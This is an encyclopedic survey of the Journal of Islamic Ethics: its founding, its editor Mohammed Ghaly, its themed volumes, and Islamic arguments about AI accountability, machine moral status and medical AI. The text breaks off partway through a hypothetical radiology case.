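# The Journal of Islamic Ethics on artificial intelligence, technology and bioethics

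## The journal, its aims and its editor

The *Journal of Islamic Ethics* (JIE) is a peer-reviewed journal about moral thought in the Islamic tradition and its bearing on present-day life. It publishes articles in English and Arabic and is free to read online. Brill, an academic publisher in Leiden in the Netherlands, has published it since 2017 with the Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics (CILE), part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU) in Doha, Qatar. Its founding editor-in-chief, Mohammed Ghaly, specialises in Islam and biomedical ethics. He has also written a good deal on artificial intelligence, mostly in other publications.

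### Founding and terms of publication

CILE opened in January 2012. It holds seminars where religious scholars and specialists from other fields work together on a contemporary problem, and it shares the results through lectures, conferences and periodicals. In April 2016, Khaled Letaief, HBKU's provost, Tariq Ramadan, then CILE's executive director, and Herman Pabbruwe, Brill's chief executive, signed a contract in Doha to give CILE its own periodical. Brill announced the terms that month in a press release, which Information Today Europe published as *Hamad Bin Khalifa University (Qatar) and Brill Collaborate on New Open Access* (2016). The journal would appear online and in print twice a year, sponsored by the Qatar Foundation, HBKU's parent body. Review would be double-blind, so authors and reviewers would not learn each other's names.

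Brill announced that the journal would also publish articles in French, but the library catalogue IxTheo lists only English and Arabic in its record *Journal of Islamic Ethics*. French did appear in the extended abstracts for the first issue. The two yearly issues have tended to come out as one, and CILE's publication list shows double issues for 2017, 2019, 2023 and 2025. CILE promised open access at no cost to authors in its *Call for Papers* for a special issue on pandemics.

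The contract also covered a book series, which is now CILE's *Studies in Islamic Ethics*. Readers can easily confuse it with the journal because the two share a publisher, a sponsoring centre and several editors. Ghaly's edited volumes on genomics and on end-of-life care belong to the series.

Most of the papers in the first issue came from a seminar on the Qurʾan and ethics that CILE held in Doha in January 2015. Mutaz al-Khatib, who convened the seminar and edited the issue, reviewed the proceedings and found gaps. He wrote one more article and invited another from Khaled Abou El Fadl, a scholar of Islamic law in Los Angeles.

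### The case for a new journal

Ghaly opened the issue with a five-page editorial, *The Journal of Islamic Ethics: A Pressing Demand and a Promising Field* (2017). He began with scholars who had made Islamic ethics a subject of critical academic study in the twentieth century, mostly in its second half: Muḥammad ʿAbd Allāh Drāz, George Hourani, Fazlur Rahman, Daud Rahbar and Majid Fakhry. The journal's predecessors were thus a handful of individuals whose main books appeared decades apart.

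Hourani, who died in 1984, sorted Muslim thinkers by the categories of modern moral philosophy. *In the Shadow of Hourani* (2023), an article in the *Journal of Religious Ethics*, criticizes this approach. It argues that the modern "isms" are anachronistic when applied to earlier Islamic thought, and that later scholars have continued to rely on them. If the criticism is right, the field needs new concepts as well as more publications.

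In its launch notice, CILE wrote that Islamic studies had been going through an "ethical turn" over the previous decade. This turn would make room for ethics in the study of Islam both as a tradition founded on scripture ("Text") and as a living reality ("Context"). CILE saw the most promise in interdisciplinary studies and in those that move back and forth between Text and Context. In a study of the second kind, a scholar might ask what the sources imply for a hospital's decision about a ventilator, and then whether that decision reveals something earlier readers of the sources had missed.

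CILE offered little evidence for the turn beyond its own expectation that the field would grow quickly, but there are some outside signs of it. The *Journal of Arabic and Islamic Studies*, for example, devoted a whole issue to *Towards New Perspectives on Ethics in Islam*, with articles on subjects ranging from the *Thousand and One Nights* to citizenship in nineteenth-century Egypt.

### Fields within its scope

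The journal generally covers ethical thinking in Islamic philosophy, theology, mysticism and jurisprudence. Its founders also listed applied fields, and the list has changed slightly over the years. Brill's 2016 version included arts, environment, economics, education, finance, gender, media, medicine, migration and human rights, politics and psychology. CILE's call for papers from the same year, *Journal of Islamic Ethics (JIE)*, omits finance, replaces medicine with "bioethics" and adds methodology. HBKU's 2021 record, *Journal of Islamic Ethics*, lists medicine again and omits both finance and methodology.

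None of these lists includes technology or AI. Technology does appear in the reasons for founding the journal. CILE's only example of work still to be done in Islamic ethics was the "plethora of ethical challenges posed by modern sciences and technologies", a phrase it repeated when the second volume came out. A paper on AI would therefore be in scope, but it would fit most naturally under medicine, economics, education or media.

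### Mohammed Ghaly

According to CILE's profile *Mohammed Ghaly*, he earned a bachelor's degree in Islamic studies from Al-Azhar University in Egypt in 1999, then a master's degree (2002) and a doctorate (2008) from Leiden University. He taught at Leiden until 2013, when he became professor of Islam and biomedical ethics at HBKU. The profile lists him as head of CILE from 2014, but *Qatar Today* (2015) introduced him as academic director and Ramadan signed the 2016 contract as executive director, so Ghaly's title must have changed.

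Ghaly's first book, *Islam and Disability* (2010), dealt with theology and jurisprudence. He then turned to genetics, and in 2015 won a grant from the Qatar National Research Fund for a project on genomics in the Gulf. He later edited *Islamic Ethics and the Genome Question* and wrote *Islamic Ethics and Incidental Findings* (2024), on what doctors should do with genetic results they were not looking for. In 2024 he chaired the World Congress of Bioethics, the first to meet in the Arab world. Muslim scholars and biomedical scientists had by then been debating such matters together for about forty years, and Ghaly told HBKU that the debate became much more organised in the early 1980s.

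Ghaly's interest in AI came later. His biography in *AI and Healthcare Ethics* (2024), a report for the World Innovation Summit for Health (WISH) in Doha, names AI alongside biomedicine as a main subject of his research, and his most recent funded project is on Islamic studies in the age of generative AI. CILE's list has three pieces by him in the JIE: the 2017 editorial, an introduction to pandemic ethics written with al-Khatib (2023), and an introduction to environmental ethics written with Birgit Krawietz (2025). His studies of AI on the same list were published elsewhere, including an article on work in *The Journal of Ethics* and a chapter on medical accountability in a legal handbook.

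### Size and reach

The JIE is small. Researcher.Life, a commercial service that compiles data on journals, counted 13 articles in 2023, and a later version of its page on the journal lists 14 for 2025. Scopus, Elsevier's database of peer-reviewed literature, accepted the journal in 2021, according to a university press release distributed by Zawya. HBKU described its own journal as the first Islamic studies journal in the Middle East to be accepted, and the first academic journal on Islamic ethics anywhere.

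Few people cite the journal so far. Researcher.Life lists 72 citations to 103 articles and a CiteScore of 0.4, which is roughly the average number of citations per article over four years. It also lists a SNIP of 1.02, a measure that corrects for how often scholars in a field cite one another, and a value near 1 is ordinary. The CiteScore can be low while the SNIP is ordinary because philosophers and scholars of religion cite sparingly. Researcher.Life doesn't date either score, and it showed the same scores beside its 2023 and 2025 article counts, so they may be old. *Faktor vpliva za serijsko publikacijo Journal of Islamic Ethics za leto 2020*, from the Slovenian library system COBISS, lists an impact score of 0.429 for 2020, which placed the journal 363rd of 576 in philosophy and 276th of 433 in religious studies.

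### The legal vocabulary

Much of the writing in the journal and related to it uses terms from Islamic law. The fast of Ramadan, a month in which Muslims do not eat or drink between dawn and sunset, illustrates several of these terms.

*Taklīf* is religious accountability, the condition of a person who has duties and must answer for them. A healthy adult of sound mind has to fast, for example, but a small child who doesn't fast does no wrong.

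*Fiqh* is Islamic jurisprudence, the human effort to derive rulings on conduct from the religious sources. For example, the Qurʾan allows travellers to postpone the fast, and jurists work out how long a journey must be to count. In his article for the first issue, *Qur'anic Ethics and Islamic Law* (2017), Abou El Fadl considers it inaccurate to call the whole of Islamic law "Shariʿah", as many writers do. For him, Shariʿah is God's perfect and unchanging guidance, while the jurists' work is fallible, and even after a diligent search a jurist can claim only that an answer is probably right.

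*Ijtihād* is independent legal reasoning by a qualified scholar on a question that the sources do not settle directly. No early text mentions asthma inhalers, so a scholar who asks whether using one breaks the fast has to reason from what the texts do cover. In *Contemporary Ijtihād, Ethics and Modernity* (2019), Al-Khatib argues that the moral purpose of ijtihād is to produce rulings that help people become morally committed, and that Islamic law could not do this in every time and place without it. In his view, modern scholars have neglected this purpose because they were busy arguing over whether the "gate" of ijtihād had closed in the Middle Ages.

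The *maqāṣid* are the higher objectives of Islamic law, classically the protection of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. The protection of life, for example, explains why a diabetic should eat if fasting would be dangerous.

Legal maxims (*qawāʿid*) are short general rules that jurists apply to many different cases. One is that harm must be removed, so a man whose broken drain floods the house next door has to repair it. Another is that doubt does not overturn certainty, so a woman who knows she washed for prayer but wonders whether something has since undone it may still pray.

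*Maṣlaḥa* is benefit or public interest as a ground for a judgment. Scripture doesn't mention speed limits, for example, but a government may impose them because they save lives. Some modern writers would let public interest suspend even the specific laws of the Qurʾan. They point out that jurists already recognise exceptions for necessity, including public necessity, and infer that public interest differs from necessity only in degree. Abou El Fadl rejects this inference. He argues that a starving person who eats pork breaks a rule to protect the higher value of life, and the rule still stands for everyone else. If general welfare can override any law, however, every moral value holds only as long as it is useful. He adds that jurists who relied on public interest in this way have ended up endorsing a wide range of personal preferences.

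### Legal rulings and ethical judgments

A ruling in fiqh traditionally places an act in one of five classes: obligatory, recommended, permitted, disliked or forbidden. Recommended and disliked acts carry no penalty either way, so the law already contains a good deal of morality. Ethical judgment still covers more. Suppose a landlord evicts an elderly tenant on the day the lease runs out. A jurist asked only about the contract would have to agree that it permits the eviction. Someone judging ethically would also want to know why the landlord did it, whether he could have waited, and what sort of person would do it. The introduction to *Key Classical Works on Islamic Ethics* (2025), a volume in the sister book series, defines ethics broadly, as covering the person who acts as well as the act.

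Muslim scholars have long disagreed about whether such judgments have a source of their own. The Muʿtazila, an early school of theologians, held that human reason can know justice and virtue. Their opponents, the traditionalists, thought reason too capricious for that and relied on revelation. Abou El Fadl takes a position between them, arguing that people can recognise many moral truths by intuition and reflection but need God's grace to grasp the whole.

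He also separates obligation from accountability. Everyone has a duty to seek what is right, but that does not mean a court may punish those who fail. Jurisprudence determines liability in this world. God alone judges the rest, and may make allowance for things no court would consider, such as the cruel parents of a person who never learned mercy.

The hardest test of the distinction is the *ḥudūd*, the fixed punishments such as lashing and amputation. Abou El Fadl acknowledges that most medieval jurists counted them as part of the eternal Shariʿah. He argues instead that the values behind the punishments, such as the wrongness of theft, are permanent, while the penalties depend on time and place. He points out that the jurists set conditions for the penalties that were almost impossible to meet, and that the Prophet told Muslims to look for doubts in order to avoid inflicting them. He reasons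 that if the punishments embodied a divine value, they could not be mitigated.

That last step is weaker than the rest. Abou El Fadl accepts elsewhere in the article that necessity can suspend some laws he regards as eternal, so an exception alone cannot show that a law is temporary. The Prophet's instruction to judges to search for reasons not to punish is better evidence, since no one is given a similar instruction about prayer. Abou El Fadl presents the article as an attempt to persuade, and concedes that accepting his view of the ḥudūd would radically change how Muslims think about them.

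## What the journal has published on technology and medicine

The JIE does not appear to have published any article on AI, robots, data or digital media. Library catalogues, citation indexes and CILE's notices listed none on 6 December 2026. These records are incomplete for the first two volumes and contain nothing from 2026, so they may be missing an individual article. A whole issue on AI would be hard to miss, because the catalogues list the issue's theme beside each article.

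The gaps also prevent an exact count by subject. The journal's main work on medicine is about the COVID-19 pandemic, the subject of at least three pieces. No article in the records is mainly about genetics, reproduction or end-of-life care. CILE has covered genetics and end-of-life care in its book series, and in September 2025 it called for papers for a seminar on reproductive ethics and kinship.

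### Themes by volume

Most volumes have a theme, and several themes came from a seminar or conference. CILE announced volumes 2 and 5 without naming a theme.

| Volume | Year | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2017 | The Qurʾan and ethics |
| 2 | 2018 | None announced |
| 3 | 2019 | Contemporary ijtihād, ethics and modernity |
| 4 | 2020 | Virtue and manliness |
| 5 | 2021 | None announced |
| 6 | 2022 | Animals (first issue) |
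| 7 | 2023 | COVID-19 and pandemic ethics |
| 8 | 2024 | Good and evil |
| 9 | 2025 | Green ethics |

Volume 3 is the most concerned with how jurists should handle new problems in general. In his introduction, *Contemporary Ijtihād, Ethics and Modernity*, al-Khatib says that many of the questions in the issue are products of the modern age. He also says that earlier Muslim writers on ijtihād had been occupied with how far scholars today should stay within the established schools of law. That dispute matters for any new technology, because a jurist who stays within a school has to find something in its books that resembles the new case, while one who moves beyond the schools can argue more directly from scripture and its purposes.

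CILE published the next volume, *Virtue and Manliness in Islamic Ethics*, in December 2020, with Cyrus Ali Zargar as guest editor. Manliness (*murūʾa*) is an old Arabic ideal of honourable conduct that includes generosity and keeping one's word.

ScienceGate, an online index of academic papers, lists six of the journal's papers from 2021 and early 2022 with abstracts. Three are about animals, one is about freedom in the Ḥanafī school of law, and one reports on a summer school about the pandemic. In the sixth, written in Arabic, Hamed Ragab Abbas compares the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas with the Moroccan philosopher Taha Abderrahmane. As Abbas presents him, Habermas regards modernity as an unfinished Enlightenment project. He wants society to give religion a place in public life again, partly to get beyond "instrumental reason", the habit of treating everything as a means to some end.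 Abderrahmane thinks Western modernity has proved bankrupt. He distinguishes it from a "spirit of modernity" that belongs to all human beings, and he wants Muslims to build their own modernity with a spiritual dimension. A critic of AI could use ideas from either philosopher, but Abbas's subject is modernity as a whole.

The theme of volume 8 also came from a conference, whose proceedings HBKU had promised to publish as a special issue of the journal. Feriel Bouhafa, who led the project, wanted a vocabulary in which scholars of Islam could talk to modern ethicists, both religious and secular. In *A Heuristic Approach to Ethics in Islam*, Bouhafa (2024) addresses an old doubt about whether Islamic ethics exists. Majid Fakhry, one of the field's founders, had described a well-meaning questioner who sees much law and ritual in Muslim life but few books on ethics. Bouhafa argues that medieval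 Muslims had no single discipline of ethics and discussed moral questions in works of philosophy, theology, jurisprudence and Sufism. A reader who looks only for treatises on virtue will therefore miss most of the material.

The journal has thus given a good part of its space to establishing what Islamic ethics is and where to find it. It is also small, and a single theme can fill most of a year's pages. This leaves little room for subjects without an issue of their own, which probably explains much of the absence of AI.

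### The pandemic issue

The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020. CILE issued a call for papers that year, with submissions due by 1 August, and hoped to have the issue online by the end of December. It suggested topics including contagion, religious rituals, quarantine, xenophobia, business ethics and triage (deciding which patients to treat first when there is not enough care for all). It also invited studies of the treatises that religious scholars and physicians had written about earlier plagues.

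A week after the deadline, CILE and a research centre in Leuven, Belgium, held a four-day summer school to prepare graduate students to work on such questions. Khalid Elzamzamy's account of the school, *Islamic Ethics and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023), is partly a guide to further reading.

The finished issue is dated 2023, about three years later than planned, but Elzamzamy's report was online in 2021, and a Georgetown University database lists Shabana's article, discussed below, under the same year. Both were too late for mosque committees deciding in the spring of 2020 whether to close their doors. Those committees needed a fatwa, a jurist's opinion on a particular question, and the journal's articles mostly study fatwas after the event.

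In the 49-page survey that opens the issue, *COVID-19 and Pandemic Ethics in the Islamic Tradition*, Ghaly and al-Khatib (2023) sort the moral questions into "historical issues", which Muslims had already debated during earlier epidemics, and "modern issues", which are more or less peculiar to COVID-19. They list the relevant primary works for each group and add a summary table and a long bibliography. The division is useful because it shows scholars where to begin. For example, they can draw on a large, old literature about whether to flee a stricken town, but medieval authors never faced the question of how to allocate ventilators.

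One of the old questions is whether disease passes from person to person and, if so, what believers should do about it. The reports of the Prophet's words and deeds (*ḥadīth*) seem to conflict. In one, he says there is no contagion. In another, he tells people not to enter a land where plague has broken out, and not to leave if they are already there. In a third, he promises the rank of martyr to a believer who dies of plague. Someone who knew only the first and third might conclude that precautions are useless, or even show a lack of faith.

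Many classical scholars avoided that conclusion by arguing that, in the first report, the Prophet denied only that disease spreads by its own power, apart from God's will. Their reading is compatible with people falling ill after contact with the sick. Ibn al-Khaṭīb, a statesman and physician who lived through the Black Death in Granada, went further. He argued that experience had shown that contagion was real, and that scholars must reinterpret a text if it contradicts what the senses plainly show.

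Shabana (2023), in *From the Plague to the Coronavirus*, argues that Muslim responses to COVID-19 continued scholars' long effort to do justice to the religious and metaphysical content of the texts while taking account of what happened in actual plagues. Jurists who supported quarantine in 2020 could therefore present it as part of the tradition rather than as a concession to modern medicine.

Shabana also traces how the tradition weighs the interests of individuals against those of the community, for example in the treatment of the dead. Islamic law requires the living to wash a Muslim's body, shroud it, pray over it and bury it. Early in the pandemic nobody knew how infectious a corpse might be, so washing it could endanger the washers and their households. The family's wish for the full rite then conflicted with the safety of others. Jurists already allowed a person who cannot use water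 to touch clean earth and wipe the face and hands instead. They could apply this substitute to the dead, or ask whether the danger was great enough to excuse even that. Shabana looks for ways of handling the bodies that are safe, dignified and consistent with Islamic norms.

Shabana calls for a balance on both questions, which leaves many cases undecided. Two jurists can agree that the family's wishes and the washers' safety both count and still disagree about what to do with a particular body. But the answer does rule out a preacher using a single ḥadīth to dismiss all medical advice, or an official cancelling a rite merely because it is inconvenient.

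### Green ethics

Ghaly and Birgit Krawietz of the Free University of Berlin edited the journal's 2025 volume, a double issue on the environment. In their editorial, *Reassembling Creation*, Krawietz and Ghaly (2025) complain that much writing on Islam and the environment either echoes global environmental debates or repeats points of doctrine uncritically. They want researchers to draw on the whole range of Islamic learning, which they divide into disciplines, sub-disciplines and specialised genres to show what there is to search.

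If a tannery pollutes a river, works of jurisprudence would help establish whose rights the owner has infringed, and works of theology what human beings owe to God's other creatures. The literature on *ḥisba*, the public supervision of markets and morals, might show who had the authority to make the owner stop. Krawietz and Ghaly mention ḥisba and Prophetic medicine, a genre that collects the Prophet's advice on health, as practical writings that belong in the search.

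The contributors use different methods. One Arabic article, *Does the Qurʾān Offer Foundational Principles for Environmental Ethics?* (2025), derives four principles directly from scripture. Mohamed (2025), in *Towards a Contemporary Islamic Environmental Ethics*, tries to get past the dispute over whether human beings or ecosystems belong at the centre of ethics. Mohamed puts God at the centre and builds an ethic from divine commands, the maqāṣid and the virtues.

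A scholar could search the same disciplines and genres for material on AI, but the search would be harder. Premodern authors wrote about the water, land and animals they lived with, but not about computers, so any link from their texts to AI has to rely on an analogy or a general principle.

### Two calls for papers

CILE hosted the 17th World Congress of Bioethics in Doha from 3 to 6 June 2024. In its *Call for Papers The 17th World Congress, 2024 Islamic Bioethics Special Issue*, CILE then asked the speakers for articles on the Islamic dimensions of bioethics, due by 2 January 2025. A paper on medical AI would have qualified, although CILE did not ask for one. The special issue does not seem to have appeared by December 2026. The 2025 volume was on green ethics, and CILE has not announced a new date or a cancellation.

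The second call, CILE's *War and Armed Conflict Ethics in Islamic Scholarship*, was for a seminar. The organisers wrote that drones, cyber warfare and artificial intelligence had created "moral ambiguities" that required scholars to re-examine traditional Islamic frameworks. They gave a central place to proportionality, the question of whether the means used in a war are justified by the ends. They also wanted authors to use older sources, including al-Māwardī and Ibn Taymiyya on government and al-Ṭabarī's chronicle, which can help show how rulers and armies applied Islamic principles in practice.

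The call set the seminar for May 2025, but the programme CILE later advertised included a public lecture on 17 November, "AI Weapons and the Future of War Ethics". The speakers were Ghaly, al-Khatib, their colleague Samer Rashwani and Magdalena Pycińska of the Jagiellonian University in Poland. This lecture is the only work on AI that has clearly come out of either call. Contributors to the seminar had until 31 December 2025 to submit full papers, and no collection seems to have appeared yet. The pandemic issue also took a long time, so the delay is weak evidence that none will.

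### A later call on scripture and new problems

CILE asked about AI more directly in February 2026, in a call for a seminar planned for that September. The seminar's subject was how scholars use scripture to judge matters it never mentions. One suggested topic was whether scriptural ethics of privacy and agency can apply to algorithms and surveillance.

The organisers described three ways such reasoning goes wrong, which the Qurʾan's command not to spy on one another can illustrate. One scholar might tie the verse so closely to seventh-century Medina that it has no force today. Another might already favour a certain data protection law and read the verse as support for it. A third might claim that the verse was always about cameras and databases. The second and third mistakes are hard to tell apart in practice, since a person who finds a modern case in an old verse usually has a view about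 that case already. A scholar could reason more soundly by first establishing why spying was wrong in the original setting, perhaps because it exposed things people had a right to keep hidden, and then asking whether an algorithm that infers someone's illness from their purchases is wrong for the same reason.

CILE also asked how far AI and climate change differ in kind from *nawāzil*, the new cases that people brought to premodern jurists. The existing methods should be able to handle AI if it is one more new case, but jurists may have to revise them first if AI changes an assumption behind those methods, such as that a human being is responsible for every decision. CILE asked, too, how anyone can tell a valid interpretation from an invalid one when Islam has no central authority.

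### The journal, the book series and events

Much of CILE's published research begins as a seminar. For the 2025 and 2026 seminars, a committee was to select abstracts, and CILE offered to pay for the authors' travel to Doha and for open-access publication. In both calls, CILE asked for papers of 7,000 to 10,000 words, which would become either a thematic issue of the JIE or a volume of *Studies in Islamic Ethics*, but it did not say how it would choose between the two.

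CILE's book series has published more work on medical technology than the journal has. Two of the seven volumes that CILE lists are about medicine, the genome volume of 2018 and *End-of-Life Care, Dying and Death in the Islamic Moral Tradition* (2022). The end-of-life volume starts from doctors' ability to prolong or hasten death as well as relieve its symptoms, which challenges older ideas of what it means to die well. A third volume, on Abderrahmane's philosophy, covers biomedical ethics among many other subjects. The remaining four deal with migration, ḥadīth, the stories of the Qurʾan and classical works on ethics. None of the seven is about AI, so the journal's gap on the subject is not simply due to CILE publishing that work in its book series instead.

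CILE has addressed AI mostly at events. On 28 and 29 September 2025, CILE and HBKU held a conference called "AI Ethics: The Convergence of Technology and Diverse Moral Traditions", which drew on several philosophical, religious and cultural traditions and covered healthcare, security, urban design, finance, work and education. HBKU's newsletter *Wamdha* devoted a special edition to the conference in October.

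## Autonomy and responsibility

Writers on ethics use the word "autonomy" for personal freedom, for a patient's right to decide and for a machine's ability to act without instruction. A woman exercises the first when she chooses where to live and what work to do, and the second when she refuses an operation. Software has the third when it marks a tumour on an X-ray without anyone telling it where to look. Personal freedom and the right to refuse treatment are claims that other people have to respect, whereas a machine's autonomy is a technical property that creates no such claim by itself.

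### Freedom in the Ḥanafī school

The Ḥanafī school is one of the four main Sunni schools of law. In *The Concept of Freedom in the Ḥanafī School*, an Arabic article in the JIE, Abdulla Iter (2021) argues that freedom influenced Islamic law as a general idea and that the Ḥanafīs turned it into a defined concept. They applied it to the family, the economy, politics and the courts.

According to Iter, the Ḥanafīs understood people's interests (*maṣlaḥa*) as freedoms and benefits, so a jurist who weighed interests was also weighing freedom. They counted life, freedom and property as the original rights of a human being, and tied freedom to *ādamiyya*, the quality of being a child of Adam. People have such rights simply by being human. Iter adds that the Ḥanafīs thought freedom helped human societies survive and flourish, and regarded it as half the wisdom behind God's creating people and revealing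 the law.

Iter also lists survival, humanity, trust, benefit, worship, intellect and power as the ideas that shaped the meaning and limits of freedom. Trust and worship suggest a freedom unlike the modern liberal kind. People have it partly so that they can serve God, and they must answer for how they use it.

Ḥanafī jurists accepted slavery, which is an obvious difficulty for Iter's claim about original rights. Islamic Law Blog's *The Emancipatory Ethic?* (2026) points out that classical jurists still tended to favour freedom when it conflicted with other doctrines. For example, the Ḥanafīs considered a slave free even if the master had used blasphemous words, freeing the slave in the name of Satan or an idol. Iter's claim is therefore more convincing as an account of what the jurists presumed than of how people lived under their law.

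Iter writes about human freedom, which he links to being human. On his account, it would be hard to extend the same legal freedom to a machine, however independently it operates, because a machine is not a child of Adam.

### The patient's right to decide

In the WISH report, Ghaly and his colleagues explain that the human body belongs to God and that the person living in it is a trustee. A trustee can make decisions, so most jurists require a doctor to obtain consent except in an emergency or when public health is at risk. A minority would let a competent doctor treat without permission, because healing is a noble act and allows the patient to return to worship. Contract law gives another reason for consent, because the doctor is selling a service and serious uncertainty about it can make the contract invalid.

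But a trustee's authority has limits. A patient may refuse surgery but may not authorise her own killing. If a doctor, with the patient's consent, does something God forbids, jurists regard the act as a sin but disagree about whether the doctor is also legally liable. Most say no, a minority say yes, and some hold the doctor liable for ending a life but not for removing an organ.

None of this changes when a doctor uses AI. WISH would also require doctors to tell patients about the AI, since it is still new and patients may not expect it. That reason will no longer apply once AI is routine. The contractual reason should last longer, because a patient who doesn't know that software will make the first diagnosis may misunderstand what she is agreeing to.

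Ghaly and his colleagues extend the idea of trusteeship to medical data. A patient could donate her scans for training AI as a form of charity (*ṣadaqa*) and set conditions on their use. She could not permit a use that violates God's rights over the body.

### Ghaly's argument from accountability

Ghaly's case against machine responsibility begins with the premise that only a being with taklīf can bear moral responsibility. According to WISH, mainstream Muslim scholars attribute taklīf to humans, angels and jinn (invisible spirits), and some claim a consensus on this. In the visible world, then, only humans have taklīf. Animals, plants and objects don't, even if some of them behave in ways that resemble reasoning.

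Taklīf requires *ʿaql*, the intellect. Al-Zarkashī, a fourteenth-century scholar, observed that the mental capacity behind accountability is a gift from God, not an acquired skill. Engineers can imitate some of what the intellect does, as with artificial neural networks modelled on neurons, but they cannot give a machine this capacity. Ghaly concludes that an AI system cannot be accountable and that its users cannot transfer their accountability to it.

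The body's role in the argument is less definite. Ghaly discussed both intellect and body in a lecture at an online winter school that CILE held with a University of Cambridge centre in September 2024. He described fatwas that equate specialising in robotics with making idols, because a humanoid robot imitates a form that only God creates, and contrasted them with the practical machines of earlier Muslim engineers, such as al-Jazarī's device for ritual washing (CILE, 2024). In the WISH report, the body matters because God made it and gave it sanctity. These points help explain why people should respect a human body, but they don't show that a being needs one to be accountable. Ghaly counts angels and jinn as accountable, although they have no human bodies.

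The premise that the intellect is a gift from God is hard to apply, because no court can see whether someone has received it. Jurists rely on outward signs, mainly physical maturity and sane conduct. If a machine showed every sign of sound judgment, Ghaly would need a reason to discount evidence he accepts in a person. A believer might also reply that God could give an intellect to a machine. Al-Zarkashī's observation implies only that engineers could not do so by themselves.

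Ghaly has a simpler argument that avoids these problems. In The Muslim News' *AI & Healthcare Ethics*, an interview at the WISH summit in Doha, he said that nobody can discipline an AI by suspending it for two months. A secular lawyer could agree. But the argument depends on current law and technology. It would weaken if a legislature let AI systems own money and pay compensation from it, while the theological argument would be unaffected.

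### Three challenges and the delegation of judgment

In *Islamic Ethical Discourse on AI*, a talk recorded in April 2023, Ghaly named three challenges for Muslim ethics. One is the "robotizing" of religious roles, such as replacing the imam who leads prayer or the mufti who issues fatwas. Another is that AI may require people to reconsider their whole worldview as well as answer particular questions. He illustrated this with ensoulment, the moment when God breathes the spirit into a human being, and with scholars' answers to engineers who had asked about making humanoid robots. The third is the search for "transcultural AI principles". In official documents, the Gulf states endorse widely shared principles such as fairness and explainability, but also insist on the region's own religion and culture.

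The idea of ensoulment supports the argument from taklīf, since a robot has no moment at which it receives a soul. In the search for shared principles, other people may accept the argument's conclusion for their own reasons, as the secular lawyer does. With the robot imam and mufti, the practical question is how much people may leave to a machine.

In The Peninsula's *Qatar Foundation experts explore the role of AI in Islam* (2025), Ghaly accepts that AI can help teach people how to pray, but says that it cannot perform a religious duty for them. He says that prayer is communication with God, and that in the visible world God has entrusted it to humans alone.

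Fatwas are a less clear case, because software can partly imitate the service a mufti provides. Dubai announced an AI-powered "Virtual Ifta" service in English and Arabic in 2019. At the winter school, al-Khatib accepted that AI could make fatwas faster and easier to obtain, but he worried about opaque algorithms, biased data and the loss of the personal relationship between mufti and questioner. He wanted a human to oversee the process. Majd Hawasly, a computer scientist at HBKU, told The Peninsula that people who put religious questions to AI are responsible for validating the answers. This is hard for people who ask because they don't know the law.

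Samer Rashwani went further at the winter school, where, according to CILE, he warned against delegating ethical decisions to AI and wanted to restrict it to collecting data and checking facts. The argument from taklīf alone does not justify this restriction, because people can delegate a task and still be responsible for the result, as a pharmacist who relies on an electronic scale is responsible for the dose. Rashwani also needs to show that people stop using their own moral judgment when they receive a verdict from a machine, or that they cannot check the verdict well enough to be responsible for it.

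### The moral status of machines and animals

Moral status, which a being has if it counts for its own sake, is separate from accountability. A newborn baby has no taklīf, yet killing one is among the gravest crimes. Ghaly therefore cannot infer from a machine's lack of accountability that it has no moral status.

Ghaly gave another reason for that conclusion in The Peninsula. Islam, he said, ranks beings in a moral order, with humans first, then animals, plants and inanimate objects. In this order, AI belongs with the objects and lacks even the dignity of an animal. The ranking depends on what kind of thing a being is, so a chess program that beats every human player still ranks below any animal. But Ghaly also called the moral standing of AI "a big question" for religions because it can sometimes outperform people.

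In the 2025 JIE article on animals, Mohamed explains how a being without taklīf can still matter. In Mohamed's view, humans have a unique honour and God created animals for human benefit, but animals have sacred value as God's creatures and people owe them kindness. Mohamed finds Peter Singer's utilitarianism and Tom Regan's duty-based ethics too narrow, partly because neither has a basis beyond the human world. The abstract and keywords don't mention machines or AI.

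Mohamed's idea that value comes from being part of God's creation doesn't settle how anyone should treat a computer, since stones and the silicon in computer chips are part of creation too. Mohamed also draws on classical Muslim philosophers who thought that creatures have natural ends, and this idea is more useful for extending the view to machines. Bethany Somma's 2021 article in the JIE finds such a view in Ibn Sīnā (Avicenna), for whom each species has its own goods and the psychological powers to attain them. *Virtue Ethics as Animal Ethics in Philosophy of the Islamic World*, also in the journal, similarly connects compassion for animals with how things can go well or badly for them.

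On this view, a horse that can never run misses something good for a horse, whereas a translation program that nobody uses only fails to serve its makers' purpose. This is a better reason for ranking machines low than their not being alive. Evidence that a machine has goods of its own could change the ranking. Not all contributors to the JIE take human superiority for granted. *Through Their Gaze* (2025), from the same volume as Mohamed's article, uses ḥadīth about nonhuman beings to challenge the belief that humans are exceptional.

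### The mind and the heart

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, published in *Religions*, Abdelnour (2025) criticizes Muslim writing on AI for dwelling on the mind. Scholars ask whether a machine can interpret scripture, issue fatwas or reason as people do. AI increasingly matches these human abilities, and Abdelnour would rather ask what it lacks.

His answer is the heart (*qalb*), which in Islamic thought is a seat of understanding and conscience as well as feeling. One verse of the Qurʾan describes people who have hearts but do not understand with them, and another describes revelation descending upon the Prophet's heart. Abdelnour argues that AI has no heart and so cannot truly understand. An imam, for example, needs intention, awareness of God and humble reverence, which a machine lacks even if it recites perfectly.

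The complaint is somewhat overstated. Abdelnour himself discusses Yusuf Çelik, who expects AI to surpass human intelligence and thinks humans are distinguished by vulnerability, moral struggle and their response to God's love. Ghaly does emphasise the intellect, but he means a gift from God that makes people answerable. This is close to Abdelnour's idea of the heart, and both men rely on something that nobody can observe directly.

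Abdelnour's discussion of users is more distinctive. Following the writer Jeremy Peckham, he asks what AI is doing to people rather than what it can do for them. The Qurʾan repeatedly tells believers to reflect, and Abdelnour treats reflection as a form of worship. A student who leaves all her thinking to a chatbot may therefore suffer spiritually as well as lose a skill. He accepts that regulation is necessary but wants reform to begin with each person's intentions. He leaves the question of how to reform the heart to further research, so a hospital could not yet turn his proposal into rules.

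He is less clear about whether technology is neutral. He writes that tools have no moral value in themselves, but soon afterwards that the neutrality of AI is "no longer tenable" because human biases shape its design. He may mean that nobody can blame the tool, although its makers can build harm into it. That reading would fit the Islamic law of liability, which assigns responsibility to a person.

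### A missed tumour

Suppose a hospital gives its radiologists an AI system that reads chest X-rays. The system marks a man's scan as clear, and the radiologist glances at it and agrees. Eight months later another doctor finds a tumour that surgeons can no longer remove.

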